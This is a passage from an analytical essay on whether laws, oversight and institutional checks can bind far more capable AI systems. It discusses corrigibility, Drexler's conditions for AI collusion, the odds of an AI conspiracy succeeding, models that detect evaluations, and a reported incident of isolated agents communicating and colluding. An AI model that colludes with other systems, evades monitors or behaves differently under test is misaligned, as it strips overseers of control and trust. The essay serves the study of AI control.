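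A stronger party might also have less use for rules. The abstract of the 2024 University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* argues that people value government by law partly because they can process only so much information, are prone to favoritism and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits would have less reason to value it. Current AI systems have biases, so the argument applies fully only to systems that nobody has built.

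### Rost's six tests

The older passages are mostly about strength, whereas Rost is concerned with understanding. He argues that theories of government all assume what he calls cognitive comparability, meaning that rulers and the people they govern have minds of roughly the same kind. Citizens who can't follow a justification can't accept or reject it, and they can't contest a decision if they can't tell that it was arbitrary.

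Rost tests the assumption by imagining a superintelligent AI system with a limited role in government, such as verifying that states comply with a treaty. The system is far more capable than any human institution, but a constitution confines it to one domain. Human institutions keep all their other powers. They can suspend or dissolve the system, and its authority lapses unless they renew it periodically. Rost also makes the generous assumption that the system at least tries to do its job, so any failures he finds come from the capability gap and not from bad motives.

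He then applies six tests, and an arrangement has to pass all of them. For each test, he gives a human case in which the gap is real but manageable.

| Test | What it asks | Human case | Problem with a superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for a decision? | A Wisconsin court let judges consult a secret risk score in sentencing but not treat it as decisive | The reasons may be beyond any citizen |
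| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks testify to legislatures | Overseers cannot judge the explanation |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators served for six months at most | It has to accept limits that it could overcome |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and override it? | Other European bodies can block the European Commission | The power to override it may exist only on paper |
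| Subsidiarity | Do decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them? | National parliaments can object to draft European laws | It can do almost any task better, so its role keeps growing |
| Resilience | Does government still work if it fails? | Regulators added layers of supervision after the 2008 financial crisis | Everything depends on one system |

Rost finds that the proposal fails four of the tests for reasons that would persist however engineers built the system. Better institutional design might fix two of these failures, subsidiarity and resilience, for example by letting a court rule on the limits of the system's mandate. Legitimacy and non-domination are harder to fix, because he thinks nobody yet has a theory of what either would mean across so large a gap. He attributes the failures on accountability and corrigibility to unsolved technical problems, with some doubt about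 both.

Rost calls the gap between an agent and its overseers bounded if the overseers can still judge the agent independently, and radical if they can no longer do so well enough to keep the checks working. He gives no threshold, though much depends on where it lies. Checks fail under a radical gap almost by definition, so the question is whether AI systems will reach one, and in which kinds of work. Overseers might be unable to judge a system's plan for an economy but easily able to judge the same system's repair of a program that they can run and test.

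Rost also separates reasoning that people are not allowed to see from reasoning that they could not follow if they saw it. The Wisconsin risk score was secret because its developer claimed it as a trade secret, and disclosure would have solved the problem. Few people may finish a judge's 200-page opinion, but a diligent reader can. A superintelligent system might reason in ways that no reader could follow. Rost expects this, since a system confined to reasoning that people can follow would lose much of its advantage. But he concedes that if the problem turns out to be one of access, which research into the inner workings of AI models could solve, the failure of legitimacy becomes a technical problem like the others. This is a large concession, because AI systems may be able to justify their decisions the way human mathematicians justify results. Mathematicians often find a result by a route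 that nobody else would have taken and then write out a proof that others can check. If AI systems can do the same, overseers may be able to check their decisions despite a very wide gap in ability.

### Why transparency, answerability and sanctions fail together

Rost divides accountability into three parts. Transparency means overseers can see what an agent did, answerability means it must justify its conduct to them, and sanctions are the penalties they can impose if they are not satisfied. In a human agency such as a central bank, one of these can fail while the others still work.

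Suppose a government puts a superintelligent system in charge of preventing pandemics, and ten years pass without one. The legislature has complete records, but nobody can follow the reasoning in them. When legislators ask the system to explain its decisions, they can't tell a sound explanation from a persuasive bad one. They can't judge by results either, because they don't know whether the system prevented several pandemics or none was coming. This leaves them unable to decide on a sanction, since it might cripple a system that had saved millions of lives.

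Adding a measure of performance may not help. If the legislature creates an index of preparedness, the system will be better than any official at raising the index without making the country better prepared. It may also be the only one able to judge whether the index still measures preparedness. Judging the index takes the same skill the overseers already lacked, so all three checks fail for the same reason.

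Sanctions hold up better than the other two, as Rost acknowledges. A patient who doesn't understand an operation can still refuse it, and a legislature can switch off a system, or decline to give it new powers, because nobody understands it. The legislature would lose the system's benefits, which might be large. But an overseer much less capable than the agent can still use this crude veto, provided the agent is unable or unwilling to block it.

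Rost sees three ways to secure that. The system might value being correctable, but then its overseers are relying on its disposition. Its design might make the limits impossible to escape at any level of ability, but nobody has shown how to do this. Or it might not be capable enough to escape, which contradicts the premise that it is superintelligent. He also mentions a possible fourth, in which the system concludes that it governs better when people trust it and so accepts correction. That would also be a disposition, though one the system had reached for itself. His human example is Cincinnatus, whom Rome made dictator in 458 BC and who resigned sixteen days later, when the crisis was over. Rost points out that Cincinnatus was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down and would have suffered if he hadn't.

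People might also stop wanting to use their veto. Legislatures that saw the system do well in one area could lawfully give it others, one by one. In an emergency, the system might exceed its mandate, succeed and receive approval afterwards. Both could happen without the system resisting anyone. Formal limits can be weak even between human institutions. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a draft European law on collective action by workers, the first time enough had done so to force a review. The Commission withdrew the draft, but said the reason was a lack of support among governments.

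### Two challenges to Rost's argument

Rost takes his tests from democratic theory, which requires that citizens be able to understand and contest how others govern them. A critic could say that he built the negative result into the method by applying these tests to a system he defines as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that rigged tests would have failed everything, but his give mixed results for existing institutions. Sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy, while central banks largely pass on accountability. He adds that each failure should make us ask whether the fault lies in the proposal or in the theory behind the test.

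The first reply is insufficient. It shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but they might still fail every possible superintelligent one, just as a front-crawl test can rank human swimmers but fail every horse, even though horses can swim. The second reply is better because it allows for the possibility that some of the failures are limits of the theory. Rost says a more favorable theory would have to base legitimacy on results, prevent domination through structural limits that hold regardless of the agent's ability, and show how the checks could again fail independently of one another.

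A second challenge is that he considers only one superintelligent agent. Several systems with different objectives might check one another, and he grants that this could change his findings, particularly those on resilience and non-domination. It could restore rough equality between the systems, where it matters, even if people were far behind all of them. But equal powers need not protect anyone weaker. In Hart's account of a world without rough equality, the strong form rival centers of power that keep an uneasy peace, and the weak seek protection from one of them. The systems might also collude, which would return people to Hume's case of the alliance nobody had managed to break up.

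Evidence from existing institutions is thin. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied the six questions to six current arrangements, ranging from sentencing software, where the gap is smallest, to the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. Legitimacy and non-domination were under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience, which depended more on how well the institution was designed. Disclosure would solve most of the problem with sentencing software, but Rost argues that it does much less for the AI companies' commitments, since recent models can detect evaluations and change their behavior.

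These are one analyst's ratings. The companies' commitments are also weak because the companies wrote them, and Rost says he cannot separate the effect of a wide gap from the effect of weak rules with his sample. Checks can also fail without a capability gap when nobody gives the weaker side the right to use them, which counts against any simple version of the view. In one of Rost's cases, the sentencing software predicted reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers did, but defendants could not inspect it or effectively contest it.

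### The child, the box and the mother

AI researchers usually make the argument with simpler analogies. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's, which Holden Karnofsky quotes in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on Cold Takes. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to advise her. She must hire someone to run the company, manage her money and make the decisions a parent would make. She gets no résumés or references, so she has to rely on an interview or a work trial that she designs herself. Some candidates want to help her, some want only to please her for now, and some plan to take her money, but all of them have reason to behave well during the trial.

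The child has complete formal authority to hire or reject anyone, but she can't tell the candidates apart, and the dishonest ones know what an eight-year-old would like to see. Karnofsky adds another difficulty, which he names after King Lear. People may behave differently once they have power than they did when someone had power over them, and no trial can safely test how they will behave with power.

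Real children with large inheritances have trustees and courts to protect them, which Cotra's story deliberately leaves out. The adults who check a trustee are about as capable as the trustee, but nobody is about as capable as a superintelligent system. The economist Robin Hanson, however, thinks that law can protect even the weak from much stronger parties. Karnofsky sees some hope for the child. She might learn to read the candidates' minds, as researchers are trying to do with AI models. She might also give whoever she hires only limited knowledge and authority, or have the candidates criticize each other so that she only needs to check simple facts. Karnofsky would not put much trust in anyone who was over 90 percent sure either way about whether AI will take over.

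Nick Bostrom made the point more generally in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided ways of controlling a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Capability control includes keeping the system in a sealed environment, restricting what it knows and shutting it down at signs of danger. Bostrom considered such measures temporary and auxiliary at best. A system that can't affect anything is of little use, and each useful connection to the world could let it escape. People would eventually have to get its motives right unless they meant to keep it locked up forever.

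Bostrom's claim is about how much we can rely on safeguards and for how long. It is often read as an argument against having them, but they are still worth having as auxiliary measures. His argument also concerns systems far beyond human ability, so it gives no reason to relax controls on the systems companies run now. It does imply that a safeguard could stay in place permanently but stop being one we can rely on.

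Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, offered a hopeful version of this view at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He suggested that developers try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts.

This may not be the only case, since elected officials oversee central banks and other expert bodies, though the gap there is much smaller. "Control" is also an odd word for what the baby has. A baby's crying works because most mothers can hardly bear to ignore it, so the baby depends entirely on the mother's disposition. If her disposition fails, the baby can do nothing, but relatives, doctors and the police can, and they are adults like her. Hinton's example therefore supports the view that checks require rough equality.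 It also shows that a good disposition can protect someone helpless for years, as it does in most families.

### Dependence as a separate source of protection

The arguments so far concern strength or intelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a different condition, institutions' need for people, which could fail even if no AI system ever outwitted anyone. Governments, companies and other institutions consider people's interests partly because of this need. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, while a company needs workers, who can leave, and customers, who can buy elsewhere. If AI systems come to do most of the work, institutions can run without most people's cooperation and will have less reason to consider their interests.

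In ordinary life, people's intelligence doesn't determine how much they depend on others. A surgeon knows far more than her patients do, but she needs them to keep coming. A ruler who lives on oil revenue may be no cleverer than his subjects, yet he doesn't need their taxes, and many political scientists think this is one reason such governments can ignore their people. Hart also saw this danger, writing that organized law brings the risk that power will be used to oppress people "with whose support it can dispense".

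Many human checks implicitly rely on powerful people's dependence on others. An official who gives an unlawful order needs subordinates to carry it out, and any of them may refuse or report it. If AI systems replaced these subordinates, the separation of duties might look the same on an organization chart, but nobody in the chain could resign in protest. Safeguards on each AI system would not solve this problem, because an auditor could find that every system did exactly what its owner asked even as the public lost its means of influencing the owner.

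Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise a related worry. They think AI systems might one day be able to cooperate with people on fair terms, but that being able to cooperate does not give anyone a reason to. People cooperate partly because they share a need for scarce food and shelter. AI systems would need energy and computing power, and supplying these would use some of the same resources, but that may not make AI systems depend on people.

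The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is a projection, and some evidence points the other way. Most rich countries support retired people generously because they vote, even though they no longer work. But a vote matters only if officials and soldiers act on the result, and so far they have been people who would have to face their neighbors afterwards. It is hard to know how much of the respect for elections comes from habit and law, and how much from knowing that a country cannot run for long against the will of its population, because no society has yet had to test this.

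### Protection for people who cannot resist

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum rejects the idea that justice needs rough equality. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she objected to theories that treat justice as a bargain between roughly equal parties who all expect to gain. Such theories either leave out people with severe disabilities, people in much poorer countries, and animals, or add them later as objects of charity. Nussbaum holds that people have a claim to a decent life because of their dignity, and that this claim is just as strong if they can't fight back or contribute. Rawls put off the question of people who lack the abilities his theory requires, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Nussbaum among the critics who thought he had failed to answer it.

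If she is right, Hume was wrong about his helpless creatures. People would owe them justice as well as kindness, and by the same reasoning a superintelligent AI system, if it had duties at all, would owe justice to human beings. But her objection concerns what the strong owe to the weak, and doesn't address what would make the strong fulfill that duty. It therefore doesn't affect Hart's claim about sanctions or Rost's about oversight, because both concern whether anyone could enforce the duty.

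Societies do enforce such duties to some extent. For example, a woman with a severe intellectual disability who lives in a care home might be unable to resist the staff or understand the accounts. Inspectors can still close the home, a court can appoint a guardian for her, and the police can arrest a carer who hurts her. None of these checks requires her to be anyone's equal, but they work because the people who run them on her behalf are capable and roughly equal to the staff.

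Courts and police protect her because enough voters and officials want them to. Where the powerful have not wanted this, courts and police have enforced the opposite, and Hart named Nazi Germany and South Africa as examples from recent memory. Her protection therefore depends on people's dispositions as well as on checks, but the dispositions that matter most are those of third parties, not those of the carer who is alone with her at night. For the same arrangement to protect people from superintelligent systems, some of the systems would have to be able to restrain the others and want to do so for people's sake.

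Voters pay for care-home inspectors partly out of self-interest, because most people know that they or their parents may one day need care. They have no such reason to protect farm animals, and the law protects farm animals much less. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar remark that nobody really doubts that pigs are sentient, but that this does little to help them. An AI system has no prospect of becoming a frail human and has no human parents, so it would have to protect people without this selfish motive.

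## The view that institutions can bind much stronger agents

A pensioner with £20,000 in a bank could not take it back by force if the bank refused to return it, and she would probably struggle to understand the bank's accounts. Her money is still fairly safe, because courts, regulators and other customers would act against a bank that stole deposits. Most of them would do so to protect their own interests, without having heard of her.

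Some writers think people could live safely among far more capable AI systems in much the same way. The systems would enforce rules on one another because each gained from the rules, and people would benefit because the rules covered them too. On this view, checks still need rough equality, but only among the strong agents that enforce them. People could be safe even if they were weaker than every AI system and none of the systems cared about them.

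### Hanson's retirement abroad

In 2009 Robin Hanson asked his undergraduates what sort of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts he had met at a recent workshop were happier to accept impressive robots, but most thought it very important to give them the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main issue.

Hanson suggested imagining that you had to leave your country and pick another. You would want one that paid for your skills, sold the things you like cheaply and kept robbery and murder rare. You would hardly look for the one with the shortest or sickliest people, or choose by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values. He argued that people should judge robots the same way, as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, because capable, law-abiding robots make better trading partners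 than feeble ones.

Once robots are vastly more capable than people, people will have few skills to sell, and Hanson compares their position to that of someone choosing a country to retire in. A retiree can live without selling her work as long as the locals respect her property, and in a very rich economy her savings could buy a comfortable life. Much of the argument depends on robots using the same law with people as they use among themselves. A court that stops one robot from seizing another's factory would then also protect the retiree's savings, so robots that wanted her money would have to tamper with an institution they relied on.

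In a follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson points out that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with strangers whose values differ from theirs. He thinks these methods depend much more on making commitments and monitoring important acts than on empathy. He accepts that robots might still wage war or steal, and that their values make some difference, but he objects that worrying about values distracts people from improving the institutions that prevent war and theft.

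The comparison with retirement assumes that people have savings, but a law that protects property does nothing for someone who owns none. Retirees who move abroad today also have a passport, an embassy and usually a home country that would take them back, while people in a world run by robots would have nowhere else to go. Hanson explains well what people in that position should want, but he says less about why the robots would keep providing it.

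### Why a majority might keep protecting the weak

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, tried to fill this gap. At first she thought that law would protect people only while AI was about as weak as they were. A strong agent gains by taking a weak one's property if the property is worth more to the strong agent than the cost of taking it plus whatever the weak one would have produced with it. As AI improves, the gap between what it and a person can do with the same resources grows, until AI gains by taking people's resources.

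Grace came to doubt this reasoning because it imagines one AI system dealing with one person. In a group without law, where nobody is stronger than everyone else combined, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until another coalition replaces it. The fighting harms everyone. Law offers a way out because a very large group commits in advance to take the victim's side whenever some members try to dominate others. A robber then faces the whole group, so the victim's own strength hardly matters. The arrangement lasts as long as the members who hold most of the group's power keep their commitment.

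She finds two supports for the commitment that don't seem unique to humans. One is that a betrayal is hard to organize. Anyone who wants to turn the majority against a minority has to persuade most of the powerful to switch sides together. Any of the people approached might report the plot, and the risk of being punished for keeping quiet gives them a reason to do so.

The other is fear of the precedent. A majority that has robbed one minority can do it again, and many of its members might belong to the next minority. AI systems may have more reason to fear this than people do, although Grace doesn't discuss it. One of today's strongest systems can expect newer models to overtake it within months, so a custom of robbing obsolete systems would soon threaten it too.

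Compassion and conformity also hold societies together, and AI systems might lack both. Most people wouldn't want to rob left-handed people even if it were legal, so the fact that nobody conspires to do it is weak evidence for the power of law. Grace suggests looking instead at groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities, foreigners at certain times and the dead. Her impression, which she says she hasn't looked into extensively, is that societies often treat these groups badly but still much better than they would without law.

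One case that fits her description is discouraging. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, out of their homes near the west coast and into camps. Many lost farms and businesses, and the Supreme Court upheld the removal two years later. Courts went on protecting other people's property. Fear of the precedent ought to keep a majority from turning on a minority, but this majority did so without bringing down the law it lived under.

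Grace explains cases like this by arguing that an obvious dividing line in society works as what economists call a focal point, an option that people settle on without discussion because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone can see the line, the powerful don't need to discuss whom to rob. They also have less reason to fear being next, because the line shows them where the robbing will stop. In 1942, for example, most white Americans could be confident that the government would not put them in camps.

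Because the line between humans and machines is very clear, Grace thinks people would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-machine mixtures, with trade and friendships across the boundary. She warns especially against separate laws for the two groups. Hanson also advises letting people and robots live among each other, under the same institutions.

This advice conflicts with most of the safeguards AI developers now use. Monitoring an AI agent's every action, or letting people shut it down at will, plainly treats machines as a separate class. People might also need special rules for their own protection. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that laws written by AI systems could demand precautions no human could take. Exempting humans would solve that problem, but it would make the distinction between humans and machines that Grace wants to avoid.

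Basing rules on what an agent is able to do would partly avoid the conflict. DeBardeleben's proposal to match controls to what a system can change would fit this approach, since a rule for anyone who can alter a power grid could cover both engineers and AI agents. But a rule for agents that can copy themselves a thousand times would still apply only to machines.

### How hard it is to organize a conspiracy

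The claim that betrayal is hard to organize depends heavily on numbers, as an invented example shows. Suppose 101 AI systems have equal power and people have almost none. A system that wants to assemble a majority needs 50 recruits. Each approach carries a 5 percent risk that the system approached will report the plot, and the risks are independent. The chance of making all 50 approaches safely is

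0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 percent. With only seven systems, the organizer would need three recruits and would succeed with probability 0.95³, about 86 percent.

These odds affect whether an organizer should try. Suppose it loses everything it has if it fails. If it needs 50 recruits, it should try only if the prize is worth more than about twelve times what it already has. If it needs three, a prize worth a sixth of what it has is enough. Grace's argument is therefore much stronger for a world with many independent powers than for one in which a few AI companies run nearly all the capable systems. As she says, it fails completely if one agent becomes more powerful than all the others combined.

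A conspiracy's odds also improve as it grows. An organizer that has got through 40 approaches has a 60 percent chance of getting through the last ten. A recruit who knows that 40 others have joined has a much better reason to join than the first recruit had, so it matters whether conspirators can prove their numbers.

The systems' independence matters even more than their number. Suppose all 101 systems run on the same underlying model, and there is a 5 percent chance that this model would report a plot. Approaching any one system is as risky as before, but either all of them would report the plot or none would, so it succeeds 95 percent of the time instead of 8 percent. Kolt expects something like this in practice, because developers will probably build most AI agents on a handful of base models.

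In the extreme case, a thousand copies of one system already have the same goals, so there is nobody to recruit. Together they count as one member of Grace's group, with the power of a thousand members.

### Drexler's division of labor

Hanson and Grace imagine AI systems that own property and look after their own interests. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that people can have the benefits of superhuman intelligence without building such agents. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes an arrangement modeled on human organizations, which already do things far beyond any individual's abilities.

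Suppose a coastal city needs a flood barrier. Several AI models compete to propose designs and criticize them. People choose a design with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialized agents build it in small steps, within a set budget and schedule. Other systems monitor spending, milestones and compliance with regulations, and report to people, who can change the plan. Drexler thinks this could work with systems at a superintelligent level, although neither the parts nor the whole would be a superintelligent agent with plans of its own.

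The danger is that the parts collude. The designers might leave a hidden weakness in the barrier's control software, and the critics and monitors might all keep quiet about it. Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that make it harder, and he pairs the second six with choices designers could make.

| What matters | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Design choice |
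|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many | Have several different systems propose answers |
| Effect of one defector | A plot that can do without some members | A plot that fails unless all join | Use varied critics, any one of which could expose it |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposing objectives | Set critics against proposers |
| Communication | Open contact between any pair | A few limited channels | Connect components only where the work requires it |
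| Repetition | Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions that others can barely observe | Use fixed models that carry no history between problems |
| Shared knowledge | Common knowledge of all the above | Ignorance of the strategic situation | Give each system only what its task requires |

As in the conspiracy example, how hard it is to collude depends on both the number of actors and the effect of a single defector. If twenty critics examine the barrier and one report is enough to expose the weakness, the plotters need all twenty to stay silent. But if they need only a majority, nine honest critics can't stop them.

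Differences between the critics guard against common-cause failures. Opposing objectives discourage silence, because a critic whose task is to find faults does worse by staying quiet. Limits on communication stop the designers from telling the critics what to overlook.

Repetition matters because cooperation often depends on later rewards. A critic might ignore a flaw if it expects the designer to return the favor, but a model that starts each problem with no memory can't trade favors this way. Finally, a critic that knows little about its situation can't tell whether other critics exist or whether people planted the flaw as a test, so it doesn't know what staying silent would achieve.

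These conditions are plausible, and an engineer can adjust most of them separately. They also have drawbacks that the table doesn't show. If any one critic can stop a plan, a single mistaken objection can stop a good one. Suppose each of the twenty critics wrongly objects to a sound design 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. Then 64 percent of sound designs will draw at least one objection, and somebody has to decide which objections are right. In Drexler's scheme people decide, so the scheme still depends on whether they can judge a dispute between systems that know more than they do.

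Drexler thinks builders would often make these design choices simply to improve quality. For some of the choices, this looks optimistic. Many customers want an agent that remembers last week's work, knows the wider purpose of a task and can talk to other agents, and each of these features makes collusion easier. A builder already worried about collusion might accept a less convenient product, but others would do so only if a regulator or a large customer insisted.

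Drexler's approach is also in tension with Hanson's. To enforce a law on one another, AI systems need to deal with each other repeatedly, remember who cheated, communicate freely and know that the others will punish offenders. Drexler lists nearly all of these as conditions that make collusion easy. AI systems that were good at policing one another would therefore also be well equipped to act together against people. Drexler wants systems that are bad at acting together, and those systems would need people to enforce the law for them.

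### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone, answer the argument from law in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* They find it hard to predict whether there will be several comparable AI systems at all. One system might get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, or several might merge or jointly build a successor to represent their combined goals. They also think a plan that needs several systems to struggle with one another is unpromising from the start.

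Suppose there are several, and they do need property rights. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for those rights to include people. Two AI systems could agree not to touch each other's possessions without ever agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Hanson's hope was that a system which robbed people would look like a thief to other systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his hen. (The law does punish someone else who takes the hen, but for the farmer's sake.)

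They also expect AI systems to have ways of trusting each other that people can't use. One system might inspect another's mind to check that it would keep a bargain. If that were too hard, the systems could redesign themselves to be easier to verify, or supervise the building of a third system that both trusted. People couldn't safely join such a bargain, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

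Inspection would make conspiracy easier. Suppose an organizer could examine the other systems first and approach only those that would agree, so that the risk of exposure fell from 5 percent to 0.1 percent per approach. It would then have about a 95 percent chance of recruiting 50 systems without being exposed. Having many independent powers, which protects people in Grace's account, would then give them little protection.

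To show why legal title might not last, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city of humans where the laws let ordinary mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. The mice vote by running across a board marked with the options. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when or how this government would fall, but they predict, though not with certainty, that the humans would end up with nearly all the real power. They argue that one can expect an arrangement so far out of balance to change without knowing how it will happen.

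A dog was once in a somewhat similar position. The New York hotel owner Leona Helmsley, who died in 2007, left $12 million in trust for her Maltese, Trouble. A judge cut the trust to $2 million, and the dog lived in comfort on part of that until she died. Humans took most of the money, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but they left the dog far more than she could have defended. If AI systems treated people that well, many would think Hanson's retirement had worked out. However, the dog kept her share because humans are fond of dogs, so her case shows only that a legal claim can survive without strength behind it when the stronger party has goodwill.

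### Which assumptions hold up

Unlike the mice, who had only nominal control in the imaginary city, people can still shut AI systems down, and this difference could matter a great deal. People start out in the enforcing majority, perhaps as its dominant members. Grace's mechanism might keep them there for some time if they used this period to build institutions that AI systems came to rely on. Starting to build them after the balance of power had changed would be much harder.

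Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about mind inspection is a forecast. Researchers with full access to a model's internal workings can read them only in part, and an AI system would also need to know that the mind it was inspecting was the one in charge. More capable systems may solve both problems, but not necessarily before people have put checks in place.

If inspection became reliable, it could also help people. An AI system that sincerely wanted to protect them could use it to find allies and identify plotters, and a conspiracy that needed every member would fail if it included even one such system. This protection would depend partly on the systems' dispositions, which Hanson had hoped not to rely on, but only some of the systems would need good ones. Those systems might be enough if they had a substantial share of the power.

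Yudkowsky has a more general objection to schemes like Drexler's. If twenty systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, he thinks it is hubris to suppose that people could prevent it. The systems might find a way to cooperate that no human had considered. Drexler thinks arguments that collusion is inevitable are ill-founded, because the outcome depends on how people build the systems and what information each one has. He is right that a system can't send a message without a channel, however intelligent it is. But he has argued only that some arrangements would prevent collusion. A city deciding whether to trust its flood barrier needs to know that its own arrangement prevents collusion, and it may have to find out by testing systems that would behave better during tests than in normal use.

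The best-documented recent case of AI systems acting together is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organization METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and acted together in the attack. For Drexler, this is a warning that systems can find a way around limits on communication, so he can't count that condition as met just because a design includes such limits.

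The incident is much weaker evidence about the rest of his scheme. OpenAI had not set these agents to check each other, and many of them had the same goal, a passing score on their tests. Wijk and colleagues also describe a general inclination to help "peers", along with some conflicts and failures of coordination. Most of the conditions for easy collusion were therefore present once the agents could talk. Having many agents didn't prevent collusion, but his scheme never relied on numbers alone, and an agent that stayed out could not make the others fail. The incident didn't show what would have happened if some of the agents had been critics from another developer, assigned to report what they saw.

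The investigation did not meet Drexler's conditions. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on one of the models that had taken part. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company might have been more independent.

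### Who would write and enforce the law

Even an effective law needs someone to keep it from changing in favor of the strong. Kolt expects AI systems to draft, interpret and enforce laws as well as be subject to them. An AI system that helped write the rules on digital currency, for example, could make them more lenient for its own transactions. If such systems wrote most of the law, using law to control them would be circular. Human legislators are subject to their own laws too, but voters can replace them and can usually find someone able to explain what a law does.

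Kolt also sees several problems with penalties. Developers may not want to build in penalties that could lose them business, a sufficiently capable system may be impossible to disable, and the threat might not deter it. Hanson could answer that other AI systems would impose the penalties. That would deal with systems too strong for people to disable, and perhaps with violations too subtle for people to notice. But the enforcing systems would still need a reason to act when the victim was human.

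One proposal is to give AI systems legal rights to make contracts and own property, so that they would have something to lose if the legal order broke down. The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that this would make people safer. The proposal is close to what Hanson had in mind, and it would give AI systems the kind of stake they lack according to the accountability asymmetry argument. Kolt warns that it could backfire. Legislatures gave corporations legal recognition partly because it was useful for trade, and some corporations then became powerful enough to shape the law in their own interests.

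Corporations are also the best evidence that law can bind something much stronger than an individual. A customer can sue a company with a hundred thousand employees and collect damages, and companies mostly pay when a court orders them to. Kolt describes the law's record with corporations and governments as mixed. In all of these cases, though, the judges, the police and the company's directors were people, and the directors could go to prison.

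## How much safety comes from checks and how much from character

When a bookkeeper's accounts balance year after year, an outsider can't tell whether she is honest or just expects an audit. The argument from human checks doesn't address this difficulty. It is based on the idea that checks on trusted people must matter because they remain in place, but organizations also keep procedures out of habit, or because nobody wants the blame for dropping them. Measuring how much a check contributes requires comparing conduct with and without it. Researchers have done this for taxes and hospital medicines, among other things, and the results vary widely.

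### What people declare when nobody else reports it

Employers report the wages they pay to the tax authority, and a computer compares these reports with workers' returns. No one else reports a plumber's cash jobs, so the authority has to rely on his own return unless it audits him.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured how much difference third-party reporting makes to tax evasion in Denmark. From a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, they chose half at random for a thorough audit, and the tax authority deliberately did not audit the rest. The auditors found that people had left out about 0.3 percent of the income that employers, banks and other third parties reported, but roughly 40 percent of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Evasion was small overall because third parties report about 95 percent of Danish income.

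The following year, randomly chosen people from both halves received letters warning them of either a 50% chance of an audit or a certain one. People who got a letter declared more self-reported income, and so did people whom the authority had audited the year before. People already declared nearly all the income that third parties reported, and neither the letters nor the earlier audits changed that. Because the letters were assigned at random, the extra income can't be due to the recipients being more honest than other people, so at least some of the missing income had been left out because people thought they could omit it.

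The latest figures from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a projection for tax year 2022, show a similar pattern. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that Americans report wages with 99 percent accuracy but misreport about 55 percent of income on which the IRS receives little or no information from anyone else, such as some rents and the earnings of some farmers and sole proprietors. In the agency's estimates for 2014 to 2016, the misreporting rate was about 6 percent where third parties reported the income but nobody withheld tax from it, and about 15 percent where third parties reported only some of it. The 2022 projection is also based on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. The IRS adds an allowance for evasion that its auditors miss, which is one reason the American figure is higher than the Danish one.

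Third-party reporting is clearly necessary to keep tax evasion low in Denmark. If Danes had evaded tax on all their income at the rate they did on self-reported income, evasion would have risen from a little over 2 percent of income to about 40 percent. This projection is crude, because self-employed people may differ from employees, and a government losing that much money would audit more. But the true figure would have to be far lower for the reports to be unnecessary.

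The same data show a good deal of honesty without verification. As far as the auditors could tell, Danes declared about 60 percent of the income that nobody else reported. Fear of audits probably doesn't explain all of this. In the United States, the IRS audits well under 1 percent of individual returns, and its usual penalty for a careless underpayment is 20 percent of the tax owed. At a 1 percent risk of audit, someone who hid $1,000 of tax would pay back $12 on average. A purely selfish taxpayer who believed those odds would declare almost no income that the IRS couldn't already see. But many people overestimate the risk, and the IRS picks suspicious returns, so honesty may not account for the whole difference.

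An audit program also works only if most people comply. Suppose an authority can audit 100,000 returns a year and chooses them so well that every one belongs to a cheat. If 500,000 people cheat, each has a 20 percent chance of being audited. If 6 million cheat, the chance falls below 2 percent, even though the auditors are just as skilled, and the lower risk encourages more people to cheat.

Third-party reporting doesn't have this weakness, since it covers every worker and costs little per tax return. It works even on a worker who would cheat given the chance, and is about as close as any human check comes to replacing character. But it relies on the employer, who could agree to pay the worker in cash and share the tax saved. Small firms can do this fairly easily. A large firm would need a second set of books that many employees knew about, and any of them might report it.

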